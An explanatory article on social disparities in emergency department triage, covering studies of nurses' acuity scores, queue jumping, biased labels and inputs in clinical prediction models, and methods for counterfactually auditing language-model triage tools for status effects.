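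They report their results as odds ratios, as do most of the studies below. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Suppose that 38% of the comparison group get an urgent level and the odds ratio for the other group is 0.73. The comparison group's odds are 0.38 / 0.62, or about 0.61. Multiplying by 0.73 gives the other group's odds, about 0.45, which convert to a chance of 0.45 / 1.45, or about 31%. That is seven percentage points lower, which is a large gap but not the 27-point drop that a reader might wrongly infer from "0.73".

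Across all complaints, the odds ratio for going straight to the high-acuity area was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.87 for Hispanic patients, compared with White patients. About 19% of White patients went straight there, so 0.76 corresponds to roughly 15% of Black patients of similar age, sex, mode of arrival and final destination. The unadjusted figure for Black patients was 11.7%, so adjusting for these differences removed about half of the gap between Black and White patients.

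The gap depended on the complaint:

| Complaint | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Any pain | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Fever | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*Adjusted odds of going straight to the high-acuity area, compared with White patients (Peitzman and colleagues).*

Nurses rely heavily on the patient's own account to judge pain and breathlessness, whereas they can measure fever and low blood pressure. Every patient with a stroke alert or one type of heart attack went to the high-acuity area under a fixed protocol, so their placement could not differ by race, language or insurance.

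Peitzman and colleagues also examined where patients had started in the roughly 52,000 visits that ended in the high-acuity area. Black patients had 47% higher odds than White patients of having started in a less urgent area and moved up later, and Hispanic patients had 27% higher odds. This is stronger evidence of undertriage than the work-ups are, because staff eventually treated these patients as high-acuity.

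*Racial Disparities in Triage Acuity and Time to Provider in Adult Patients* (2026) covers 854 adults who came to one hospital with fever. Black patients had an odds ratio of 0.6 for getting level 2 instead of level 3, after adjustment for vital signs, insurance and employment. Patients at level 2 waited an average of 60 minutes to see a doctor or other provider, compared with 130 minutes at level 3. If this is right, a thermometer reading protects patients less than Peitzman's table suggests. But the sample is small, and some of the other estimates are very imprecise. For example, the odds ratio for a raised heart rate could be anywhere from 10 to 354. Nurses also still have to judge how ill a patient looks, even when they have a temperature reading.

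Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) compared nurses' decisions with the rules of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which they coded as an algorithm that applies the same criteria to every patient. They compared matched patients using data from 1.4 million visits. The gaps were largest among patients the algorithm rated as lower risk.

When a patient is plainly in danger, the triage criteria leave the nurse little choice. When the criteria point to a less urgent level, a nurse can still assign a more urgent one because the patient looks grey or seems frightened, or because something in the story is worrying. Good nurses often give patients this benefit of the doubt. If they give it to some patients more readily than to others, two people with the same symptoms will get different levels, even though the nurse has rated neither below what the criteria require.

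A nurse could justify assigning triage level 2 or 3 to an adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104. Only a comparison of many similar patients would reveal a pattern in who is assigned level 2.

Most measures of triage error would miss the extra urgency that some patients gain from the benefit of the doubt. Under the rules that Sax and colleagues wrote, a patient who uses two types of resource and needs no critical intervention counts as correctly triaged at either level 2 or level 3. Choosing level 2 is therefore not counted as overtriage, though it could shorten the patient's wait by an hour or more. This may be why Sax and colleagues did not find more overtriage among White patients, as one would expect if nurses gave them the benefit of the doubt more often.

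### An experiment with actors

An experiment can come close to showing how a nurse would have scored the same patient with a different skin colour, which hospital records can't show. For *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), researchers filmed four triage cases three times each, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor. Each nurse saw one randomly chosen version of each case and assigned a triage level. The correct levels came from the ESI handbook. The researchers invited 805 nurses at five emergency departments, and 191 of them completed 721 cases in total.

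Nurses undertriaged 24% of the Hispanic actors, 22% of the Black actors and 18% of the White actors. The order matches the hospital records, but differences at least this large would occur about half the time even if race had no effect (p = 0.48).

The results change somewhat after adjusting for the actor's sex and for differences between cases, nurses and departments. In the adjusted model, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic than for White actors (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 182% higher) and 53% higher for Black than for White actors (9% lower to 156% higher). By convention, only the Hispanic result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to show that nurses are biased against Hispanic patients and fair to Black ones. The Hispanic result would also lose its significance under any standard correction for two comparisons.

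On a separate question, nurses thought 37% of the Hispanic actors very likely to need admission, compared with 48% of the Black actors and 49% of the White actors. This difference is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.02). But the nurses' choice of where to send the patient (the trauma bay, a room, a hallway or the waiting room) did not differ by the actor's race.

Only 24% of the invited nurses took part, and those who volunteer for a triage study may be more careful than their colleagues or more aware of its purpose. They also scored the cases without the pressure of a full waiting room. Both factors would probably reduce any bias in their scores. Differences in acting could skew the result in either direction. Nurses were randomly assigned to videos, but the three actors may not have been equally convincing at being in pain, and with only four cases, one subdued performance could account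 for a good part of the difference.

The experiment is best read as weak support for the findings from records. Its estimates point in the same direction and are about as large as one would expect from those findings, but they are too imprecise to be conclusive on their own. The experiment would be well worth repeating with several times as many nurses and several actors of each race for every case.

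### From the score to the queue

A fair score doesn't guarantee a fair wait. Nurses sometimes give so many patients the same level that it can hardly determine the order. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, looked at 78,411 visits by children with behavioural or mental health problems. Nurses had put 83.5% of them at level 2, largely because the handbook recommends that level for any child who may be a danger to themselves or others. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that staff may then fall back on their own judgment about whom to see first. (In the same data, undertriage was more likely among Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking children, after adjustment.)

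*Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues at Yale, 2023) examined the order in which patients got beds, using 314,763 visits to two emergency departments between 2017 and early 2020. Staff were expected to take the most urgent patient first and, among equally urgent patients, whoever had arrived earliest. The researchers defined an unexplained queue jump as a patient getting a bed ahead of someone more urgent, or ahead of someone equally urgent who had arrived earlier.

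Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla arrive in the waiting room in that order. Ana and Ben are at level 3, and Carla is at level 2. The next free bed should go to Carla. If the nurse calls Ben instead, he has jumped ahead of both Ana, who had waited longer at the same level, and Carla, whose condition is more urgent.

Staff passed over 28.8% of patients at least once, and 22.7% of patients went in ahead of somebody who was due to go first. Many of these decisions must have been sound, since a patient can, for instance, have a seizure in the waiting room. The records did not show why staff called each patient.

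Sound reasons of this kind should affect all groups about equally, but the queue jumps did not. After adjustment for age, triage level, crowding, staffing and time of day, staff passed over Medicaid patients 11% more often than privately insured patients. They passed over Black and Hispanic patients each 5% more often than White patients, and Spanish speakers 6% more often than English speakers. The gaps were wider in who went ahead of someone at the same triage level. The odds of going ahead were 24% lower for Medicaid patients than for privately insured patients. Compared with White patients, the odds were 16% lower for Hispanic patients and 8% lower for Black patients.

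Each of these estimates adjusts for the other factors, so a Black patient on Medicaid would tend to face both disadvantages. Sangal and colleagues also treated every ESI score as correct. If a nurse had wrongly scored Ana at level 3 instead of level 2, they would have counted Carla going in first as the correct order. Any bias in the scores therefore adds to the bias in the queue.

Other hospitals show similar patterns. Lin and colleagues found that Black patients waited longer for a room than White patients with the same score. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* covers 173,856 visits at ESI level 3. In that study, 52% of uninsured patients waited at least half an hour, compared with 47% of insured patients. The share was 54% for Hispanic patients, 47% for Black patients and 44% for White patients. These percentages are unadjusted, so differences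 in how often each group arrives at busy times or by ambulance may explain part of the gaps.

Staff at Yale usually did not know a patient's insurance when they chose whom to call, so the Medicaid result probably does not reflect a reaction to the insurance itself. Hazar Khidir, one of the researchers, suggested in Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* that a better-off patient may have a regular doctor who phones ahead. The study adds that privileged patients may expect prompt service and be readier to ask for it, and that staff may bend rules for them more easily. Nurses could also infer a patient's social standing from clothes and manner of speaking, although the study did not measure those.

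A doctor's phone call about a patient resembles the calls that announced trustees in New York, but it may also contain real clinical information, such as an abnormal blood test from that morning. Acting on the call can be correct for that patient and still be unfair to others in the waiting room, because people on Medicaid have more trouble finding a doctor to call for them.

Among the 10,634 most urgent arrivals, which included cardiac arrests, gunshot wounds and stroke alerts, Sangal and colleagues found no significant link between social factors and being passed over. This agrees with Peitzman's finding that differences disappeared when protocols determined what to do. But the group is only 3.4% of visits, so the study could have missed modest differences.

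The measured harm from queue jumping is slight. Patients whom staff passed over had 2% to 3% higher odds of leaving before their care was complete, and part of this result depended on which unusually busy or quiet periods the researchers excluded. The researchers found no link between being passed over and return visits within 72 hours or a later need for more intensive care. An extra wait is usually unpleasant rather than dangerous, at least for patients assigned the right acuity level.

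### Whether unmeasured severity explains the gaps

A serious objection to all the studies of hospital records is that nurses could see signs of illness that researchers can't find in the records, such as sweating, pallor or difficulty finishing a sentence. If White and privately insured patients tended to be visibly sicker than others with the same complaint, they would rightly get more urgent scores and earlier rooms.

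Some of the racial gap in triage scores may reflect real differences in severity that come with age. In the 2023 study by Joseph and colleagues, the median age was 56 for White patients, 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients, and a fall is usually more dangerous at 80 than at 30. Among patients under 50, the gap between Black and White patients with falls was 0.10 of an ESI level, half the 0.20 found across all ages. For chest pain, the gap barely changed, from 0.07 to 0.06. Age-related severity therefore explains much of the gap for falls but little of the gap for chest pain. The study did not adjust for vital signs, so it can't rule out other differences in severity.

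Patients' later outcomes are harder to reconcile with the objection that Black patients were less ill than their charts suggest. If they were, fewer of them should have needed more urgent care after a nurse rated them as able to wait. But Peitzman and colleagues found that Black patients were more likely to have started in an area with too low a level of care, and Sax and colleagues found more undertriage among them. A group with more critical illness will have more missed cases even when nurses judge everyone equally well, but this could explain the findings only if the Black patients were sicker, which contradicts the objection.

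The choice of what to adjust for can nevertheless reverse a result, as a Dutch study of neighbourhood wealth shows. *The influence of socioeconomic status on pre-hospital triage in the Netherlands* (Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues, 2025) covers about 160,000 injured people whom ambulances took to hospital, in a country where everyone has health insurance. It defines undertriage as taking a severely injured patient to a hospital other than a top-level trauma centre, so the measure reflects where patients were taken rather than their acuity scores. Among severely injured patients, 14.9% of those injured in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods were undertriaged, compared with 25.9% of those injured elsewhere.

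Those figures show crews favouring poor areas, but they don't adjust for distance. Poor Dutch neighbourhoods are mostly in cities, at a median of 7.5 km from a top-level centre, compared with 20.3 km for other neighbourhoods. After adjustment for distance, type and severity of injury and vital signs, the odds of undertriage were 30% higher in the poor areas, with an interval from 3% to 63%. The odds of taking a lightly injured patient to a top-level centre were 35% lower there. Both results fit the idea that crews required stronger evidence of severe injury in poor neighbourhoods, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on having corrected for distance properly. The study also classified patients by where they were hurt, so it counted a wealthy visitor injured in a poor neighbourhood as a resident.

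Unmeasured severity can also disadvantage poorer patients. Khidir told Yale Daily News that people on Medicaid may struggle to find a doctor who accepts it, and so arrive with undiagnosed illnesses. Their charts make them look healthier than they are, so a nurse who reads every chart the same way would undertriage them even without prejudice.

Some figures fit this account. In the study by Joseph and colleagues, patients with chest pain had an average triage level of 2.65 if they had no primary care doctor in the hospital network and 2.57 if they did, a gap about as large as that between Black and White patients. Kaiser's hospitals in California knew less about patients who were not members of its health plan, and those patients had a 15% higher risk of undertriage and a 10% higher risk of overtriage than members. Training nurses to notice their own prejudices would not help either group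 much, because the nurses lack the patients' medical history.

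## How unequal care enters models built from hospital records

A statistical model has only what the hospital recorded, while a nurse can ask for a patient's missing medical history. The model is trained to reproduce the decisions that staff made in past visits.

To build a triage model, developers list what staff knew when the patient arrived at each past visit (the inputs) and choose which recorded result the model should predict (the label). A program then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers set cut-offs that turn scores into triage levels.

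Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients similar to the adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104, and nurses put 200 of them at level 2. A model trained on the nurses' levels would give the next such patient a score of 40% for level 2. Now suppose half of the 500 had private insurance and half had Medicaid, and nurses chose level 2 for 45% of the privately insured patients and 35% of those on Medicaid. If insurance is one of the inputs, the model will give patients with the same symptoms different scores depending on their insurance, although nobody wrote a rule about it.

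The same records might include a trustee whom a nurse moved up to level 2 after a phone call. One such case in 500 raises the score by only a fifth of a percentage point, so rare favours affect the average far less than differences in how staff treat large groups of patients do.

### Staff decisions as labels

A model's score estimates how likely the label is. If the label is a staff decision, the score mixes how ill patients are with how reliably staff recognise their illness. Leaving false alarms aside:

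chance that staff flag a patient = chance of a true emergency × share of true emergencies that staff recognise

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 300 true emergencies. Nurses flag 270 of the emergencies in group A and 240 in group B, and they flag no one else. A model that copies the nurses perfectly will miss 30 emergencies in group A and 60 in group B. But if developers test the model against the nurses' decisions, it will score 100% in both groups, because the test counts every missed emergency as a correct answer.

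A model that doesn't copy the nurses perfectly may be fairer but look less accurate. Suppose that emergencies look the same in both groups and that no input reveals a patient's group. Nurses flagged 510 of the 600 emergencies, so the model will give every emergency a score of 85%. Nurses flagged only 80% of the emergencies in group B, so the model seems to overrate these when measured against the nurses' decisions. A developer who lowered group B's scores to match would restore the nurses' bias.

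Nurse-assigned ESI levels are a convenient label because almost every visit has one, but they include the racial gaps in nurses' scoring. Developers often use later outcomes instead, as in TriageGO, a decision support tool that Johns Hopkins Hospital introduced in 2016. *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (Teeple, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a version made of three models. These predict admission to hospital, an emergency procedure within 12 hours of leaving the department, and a "critical outcome", meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care. The tool converts the three risks into a single triage level. For instance, a 15% risk of either a critical outcome or an emergency procedure is enough for level 1.

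Outcome labels can partly correct for nurses' mistakes. If a nurse undertriages a patient who later goes to intensive care, the visit counts as a critical outcome regardless of the nurse's score. But this works only if somebody at the hospital catches the mistake. If doctors wrongly send a patient home and the patient gets worse there, the visit goes into the training data as one that did not require admission.

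Changing the label can also replace one gap with another. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) examined 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston, matching Black and White children on complaint, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation, medical history and many other details. Black children had 30% lower odds of being assigned triage level 2, and those who were assigned it had 14% lower odds of admission than White children at the same level. A model trained on either triage level or admission would therefore tend to rate Black children as less urgent than similar White children.

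Some of the gap in admissions may be due to differences in illness that the matching missed. Among children who lived near the hospital, Black children were more likely to be admitted than similar White children, but the reverse was true of those who lived far away. Families may travel a long way mainly for complicated illnesses, and records don't fully capture how complicated an illness is.

Admission to intensive care is a staff decision as well, and *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* (2019) acknowledges that hospitals may apply different criteria. Prompt treatment can also hide how ill someone was. If staff treat privileged patients sooner and so keep more of them out of intensive care, a model will learn to underestimate the danger of those patients' symptoms. Unequal care could therefore bias a model trained on this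 label in either direction.

Some models predict emergency visits in order to find patients who need more support. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) tested one such model and found that it identified the largest share of future emergency visits among African American patients and in the least advantaged neighbourhoods. People who can't easily see a regular doctor may rely on the emergency department instead, so their visits could overstate how ill they are compared with others.

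### Cost as a measure of need

The best-known demonstration of a biased label comes from outside the emergency department. US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied widely used software made by Optum. They had the software's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later health and costs.

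The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically selected patients for the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

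Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that mistrust and discrimination may also reduce the care Black patients receive. A model that uses predicted cost to judge illness will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if it predicts cost accurately.

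To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an idealised figure. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their label, and the differences between these were smaller but still large:

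| Label | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

*Three models trained on the same data with different labels (Obermeyer and colleagues). Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.*

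Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged, and made it only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The number of chronic conditions is still an imperfect label, because it includes only diagnosed conditions, and people with less access to doctors get fewer diagnoses.

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. But it called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because the score was only one of several things meant to guide selection, including the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures weaken this defence. Doctors reviewed many of the patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if staff had chosen at random among patients with the same score, and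 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. Doctors corrected very little of the bias, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on nurses to correct a triage tool.

The researchers then worked with Optum to test a label that combined health with cost. This label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The 2019 paper describes this as a first step towards a future version of the program, so the 84% reduction is an experimental result, not a change in patients' care.

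Developers now have more ways to detect the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that compares possible labels for signs of bias using only 1,024 patients. Some vendors have also tested their own products. Milliman (2020) reported no racial bias in two of its models for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, under the definition Obermeyer and colleagues used. But ordinary accuracy checks will not reveal a bad label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed conventional validation as a label, because hospitals measure it reliably and it predicts the use of care well.

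### Inputs that carry earlier judgments

Even when a model is trained on a sound label, its inputs can reflect social standing. Optum's program used insurance type as an input, but other inputs have a less obvious link. Coggan and colleagues trained a model to predict admission, and two of the inputs it relied on most were the nurse's ESI score and the distance from the child's home to the hospital. Distance may be related to how serious the illness is, but it also depends on where a family can afford to live.

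The ESI score is a more serious problem, because a tool that uses it as an input passes on the nurse's judgment even if the tool is trained to predict an objective outcome. In Coggan and colleagues' model, a less urgent ESI score lowered the prediction more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, and an urgent score raised it more for White children. If a nurse wrongly gives a Black child level 3, the model may add to the mistake.

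Measuring devices can introduce errors that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high on darker skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives them as an example of measurement bias in hospital records. ESI calls for a second look when an adult's oxygen saturation is below 92%. If the device reads three percentage points too high, a patient whose true level is 90% will register as 93%, which gives neither the nurse nor a model any warning.

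### Diagnoses missing from the chart

Hospital records can also mislead a model through what they leave out. Many triage models take a patient's medical history from the "problem list", the part of the electronic chart where clinicians enter diagnoses. If heart failure isn't on the list, the model receives a zero for it, whether the patient doesn't have it, nobody diagnosed it, or nobody entered the diagnosis.

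According to *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), developers commonly assume that a laboratory test nobody ordered would have been normal. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, this assumption will make that group look healthier. The paper cites a 2017 review of 107 risk models based on electronic records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

Teeple and colleagues tested how much missing diagnoses matter in a triage model patterned on TriageGO. Three of the seven researchers worked for Beckman Coulter, the company that sells TriageGO. They used 61,782 visits by Black and non-Hispanic White adults to the Johns Hopkins emergency department in 2016 and 2017. For each visit in the test data, they made one prediction using the problem list at triage and another using the list at the end of the visit, when staff had often added diagnoses. The difference between the two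 roughly shows the missing entries' effect on the prediction.

More complete lists made the model better at identifying patients who would need admission. The usual measure is the c-statistic, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who was not. The c-statistic rose from 0.77 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.74 to 0.80 for White patients. At a 20% risk cut-off, the share of admissions the model missed fell from 42% to 27% for Black patients and from 39% to 23% for White patients, but the model produced more false alarms, especially for White patients.

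Missing diagnoses therefore made the model considerably worse for both races, but the study provides little evidence that they cause a large racial gap at this hospital. It may understate the gap because the method can fill in only diagnoses that staff eventually recorded. The problem list was empty at triage in about 36% of visits by both Black and White patients. By the end of the visit, it was still empty for 24% of visits by Black patients and 20% of visits by White patients. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen or to go home from the emergency department, so staff had fewer chances to complete their lists.

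The overall improvement is probably overstated for a different reason. Some conditions began after triage, so no chart could have included them at that point. The results held when the researchers left out late additions of sepsis and acute kidney injury, the two important conditions most likely to arise during a stay. But staff also have more time to update the lists of patients they admit, so a longer list is partly a sign of admission.

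The missing information may matter more for income than for race. Johns Hopkins serves a mostly Black population, and some of its White patients may have come from further away and have records elsewhere. The study did not compare patients by income or insurance, although people who often change insurers and clinics are the most likely to have scattered medical histories.

### Scores that ration scarce care

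Hospitals also use severity scores to decide who gets an intensive care bed or an organ. Most are short formulas a doctor could work out by hand, but researchers fit them to past patients much as they fit triage models, so they can have the same faults.

An American Heart Association score estimates heart failure patients' risk of dying in hospital and helps doctors decide whom to send to intensive care. It includes race and gives Black patients a lower risk. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. In the data behind the score, Black patients died in hospital less often. Other research had found that patients who had already seen one of a hospital's cardiologists were more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and that fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients in the data may therefore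 have received unusually good care. If so, the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients at a hospital that serves mainly poor people.

Kidney formulas show how hard such a problem can be to fix. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Older formulas also included race, and gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same creatinine level. Critics argued that this made Black patients wait longer for transplants. Coots and colleagues reply that the adjustment made the estimates more accurate, and that hospitals that dropped it without a replacement made Black patients look sicker than they were, which risked unnecessary treatment. Researchers have since replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, which gives approximately correct estimates for both groups. This seems the best solution,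 since it replaces a proxy with a better measurement. OPTN, the US organ transplant network, barred the race-adjusted formulas for transplants in 2022, and in 2023 it began to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the formulas had delayed.

Creatinine also put women at a disadvantage on the liver waiting list. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) ranks patients by their risk of dying soon, and higher creatinine raises the score. Women usually have less muscle, so a woman whose kidneys are as damaged as a man's tends to have less creatinine and rank below him. The version that the US transplant system adopted in 2023 adds 1.33 points for women.

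Overestimating severity can do as much harm as underestimating it, depending on how a score is used. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several US states planned to ration ventilators, if they ran short, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives up to four points for each of six organ systems. *Introducing the Team Card* cites work by Sarkar and colleagues, who found that intensive care scores predicted too many deaths, particularly among Black and Hispanic patients. Exaggerating a patient's danger gets that patient seen sooner in an emergency department, but lowers the patient's priority under a plan that gives ventilators to the people most likely to survive.

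### Why deleting race or income is not enough

Removing race, income and insurance from a model's inputs may not remove the bias. Optum's program excluded race, but its scores were still biased because of the label it was trained to predict.

The remaining inputs can also reveal information that developers removed, such as race. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (2026) tested ways of filling in missing race and ethnicity in children's hospital records, and concluded that combining details about the child and the neighbourhood could give good accuracy. If nurses gave less urgent scores to patients from certain ZIP codes, a triage model can learn that pattern from the ZIP code alone, without guessing anyone's race. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that developers face a hard choice, since most data carry some trace of past bias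 and they cannot delete all of it.

Still, deletion can help. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two models on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. The models were identical except that one included race. Both were right about 76.8% of the time, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. But they differed in the share of actual admissions they caught:

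| Patients | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 48.9% | 38.9% |

*Share of admitted patients whom each model predicted would be admitted (Licoppe and colleagues).*

Including race made the model miss many more admissions of Black and Hispanic patients. Without race, the shares it missed were still 11 and 16 percentage points higher than for White patients. These gaps don't prove bias, because a single cut-off tends to miss more of a group's true admissions when admissions are rarer in that group, and doctors admitted 43% of White patients but only 28% of Black and 25% of Hispanic patients. Both models also used the nurse's triage level, so deleting race did not remove any effect that race had on that level.

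In other cases, leaving out race makes predictions less accurate for the people the omission is meant to protect. Coots and colleagues built two simple models of diabetes risk and found that the one without race underestimated Asian people's risk, so it would fail to recommend screening for some who needed it. The practical difference was small, since both models gave 94% of people the same recommendation and, by the researchers' rough estimate, including race raised the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

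Whether to include race or income depends largely on the label. Coots and colleagues used blood tests as well as earlier diagnoses to establish who had diabetes, so their label did not depend only on who had seen a doctor. With a label like that, race can help a model account for real differences in risk. If the label is a nurse's score or a doctor's decision to admit, the same information helps the model reproduce unequal treatment more exactly. In the two-group example, a model given each patient's group could match the nurses perfectly, including the 60 emergencies they missed in group B.

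A hospital can remove a detail from a model's inputs and still keep it in its records. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to checking a model for unfairness than to making its predictions. They needed the hospital's records of race to report how many admissions each model missed among Black and Hispanic patients. A similar failure among poor patients would be much harder to find without records of income.

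## How to test a triage tool for status effects

When a model misses more admissions in one group than another, part of the gap may come from differences in how ill the patients are. A counterfactual test rules this out by running the same clinical case twice and changing only one non-clinical detail. It resembles the experiment in which researchers filmed each triage case with three actors, but software can run hundreds of cases, and differences in acting can't affect the results.

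### From one case to a rate

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten language models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They used 352 real visits to a children's emergency department and followed the same steps for each:

1. Give the model the clinical case alone and record the ESI level it assigns. This is the baseline.
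2. Add one line of context, such as a note that the family needs an interpreter, and leave the symptoms and vital signs as they were.
3. Run the model again with the same instructions and settings.
4. Compare the two levels.

The comparison gives the shift:

shift = new ESI level − baseline ESI level

Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive shift means the model now rates the patient as less urgent. If a model puts the adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 at level 3, then at level 2 when the text adds that the patient sits on the hospital's board, the shift is −1.

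Four figures summarise the shifts across all cases:

- undertriage rate = cases with a shift above 0 / all cases
- overtriage rate = cases with a shift below 0 / all cases
- rate of large shifts = cases that moved by more than one level / all cases
- mean shift = sum of all shifts / all cases

"Undertriage" here means a rating less urgent than the model's own baseline, which may be wrong. If the baseline rating for a sprained ankle is level 2, a phrase that moves it to level 4 has improved the answer. The test therefore measures consistency, so accuracy needs a separate check.

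The mean shift can be badly misleading on its own because increases and decreases in urgency cancel out. The added lines changed 40.75% of the levels assigned by GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. It rated 20.41% of the cases as more urgent and 20.34% as less urgent, and the changed ratings moved by about 1.7 levels on average. Yet the mean shift was −0.009, which would suggest near-perfect fairness.

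A tool could also pass the test by ignoring everything a tester adds. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding findings that should matter. Their steadiest model, a small one they had trained further on triage cases, changed only 5.27% of levels in response to non-clinical context. It assigned a more urgent level to every case when the added line said the child was having a seizure, and to 90% of cases when the line described severe pain.

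### Noise and neutral phrases

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can assign different triage levels to the same text. Aljohani and colleagues ran each of ten models five times on identical cases. Seven gave the same answers every time. MedGemma-4B-PT gave the same answer in all five runs on only 3.72% of cases, and they excluded it because they couldn't have told a status effect from its ordinary variation.

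Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this variation in six models, using yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient is at level 1 or 2. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat runs disagreed. Turning off random word choice ended the disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through an outside company's service still varied. A hospital should therefore measure the noise in the set-up it will use.

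An obvious next step is to subtract the noise from the flip rate, the share of cases whose answer changes in either direction. This can hide a real effect. Suppose a model puts our patient with abdominal pain at level 2 in 50% of runs without a status phrase and in 60% of runs with it. Two runs without the phrase will disagree half the time. One run without it and one with it will also disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula for a yes-or-no decision:

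expected flip rate = average noise of the two versions + (change in probability)²

Here the average noise is 49%, and the 10-point effect adds only one point. The direction of the changes is much more informative, because 30% of such comparisons move to the more urgent level and 20% to the less urgent one.

Repeat runs also can't show whether any extra words would have had the same effect. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repeat runs, but changed two-fifths of its triage levels when Aljohani and colleagues added a line. To attribute such changes to the line's content, a tester also needs to run the same cases with a neutral line in its place.

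*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters to compare edits to a patient's details with neutral rewording. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of one model's answers, but rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The paper also reanalyses an earlier study of medical advice, covering 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of these, the edit had more effect than random noise, but in 12 of those 14 its effect could not be distinguished from that of rewording. The dataset had only 100 cases, so this is weak evidence that the edits had no effect beyond that of rewording.

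The neutral text should be about as long as the status phrase, because rewording more of the text can change more answers. On one question, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Neutral sentences are also hard to write. Yang and colleagues tried "A family member came with me to the appointment", but a triage nurse might reasonably care whether someone is there to watch the patient.

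Another control is to pair each phrase with its opposite. When Aljohani and colleagues added a line telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, that the patient spoke English, the model changed its urgency level in 19% of cases (14.2% less urgent, 4.8% more urgent), although most readers would have assumed English anyway. When the added line instead described the patient as needing an interpreter, the model rated 8.8% of cases less urgent and 17.1% more urgent. Comparing the two versions with each other isolates the effect of language, because both contain an extra line that the baseline lacks.

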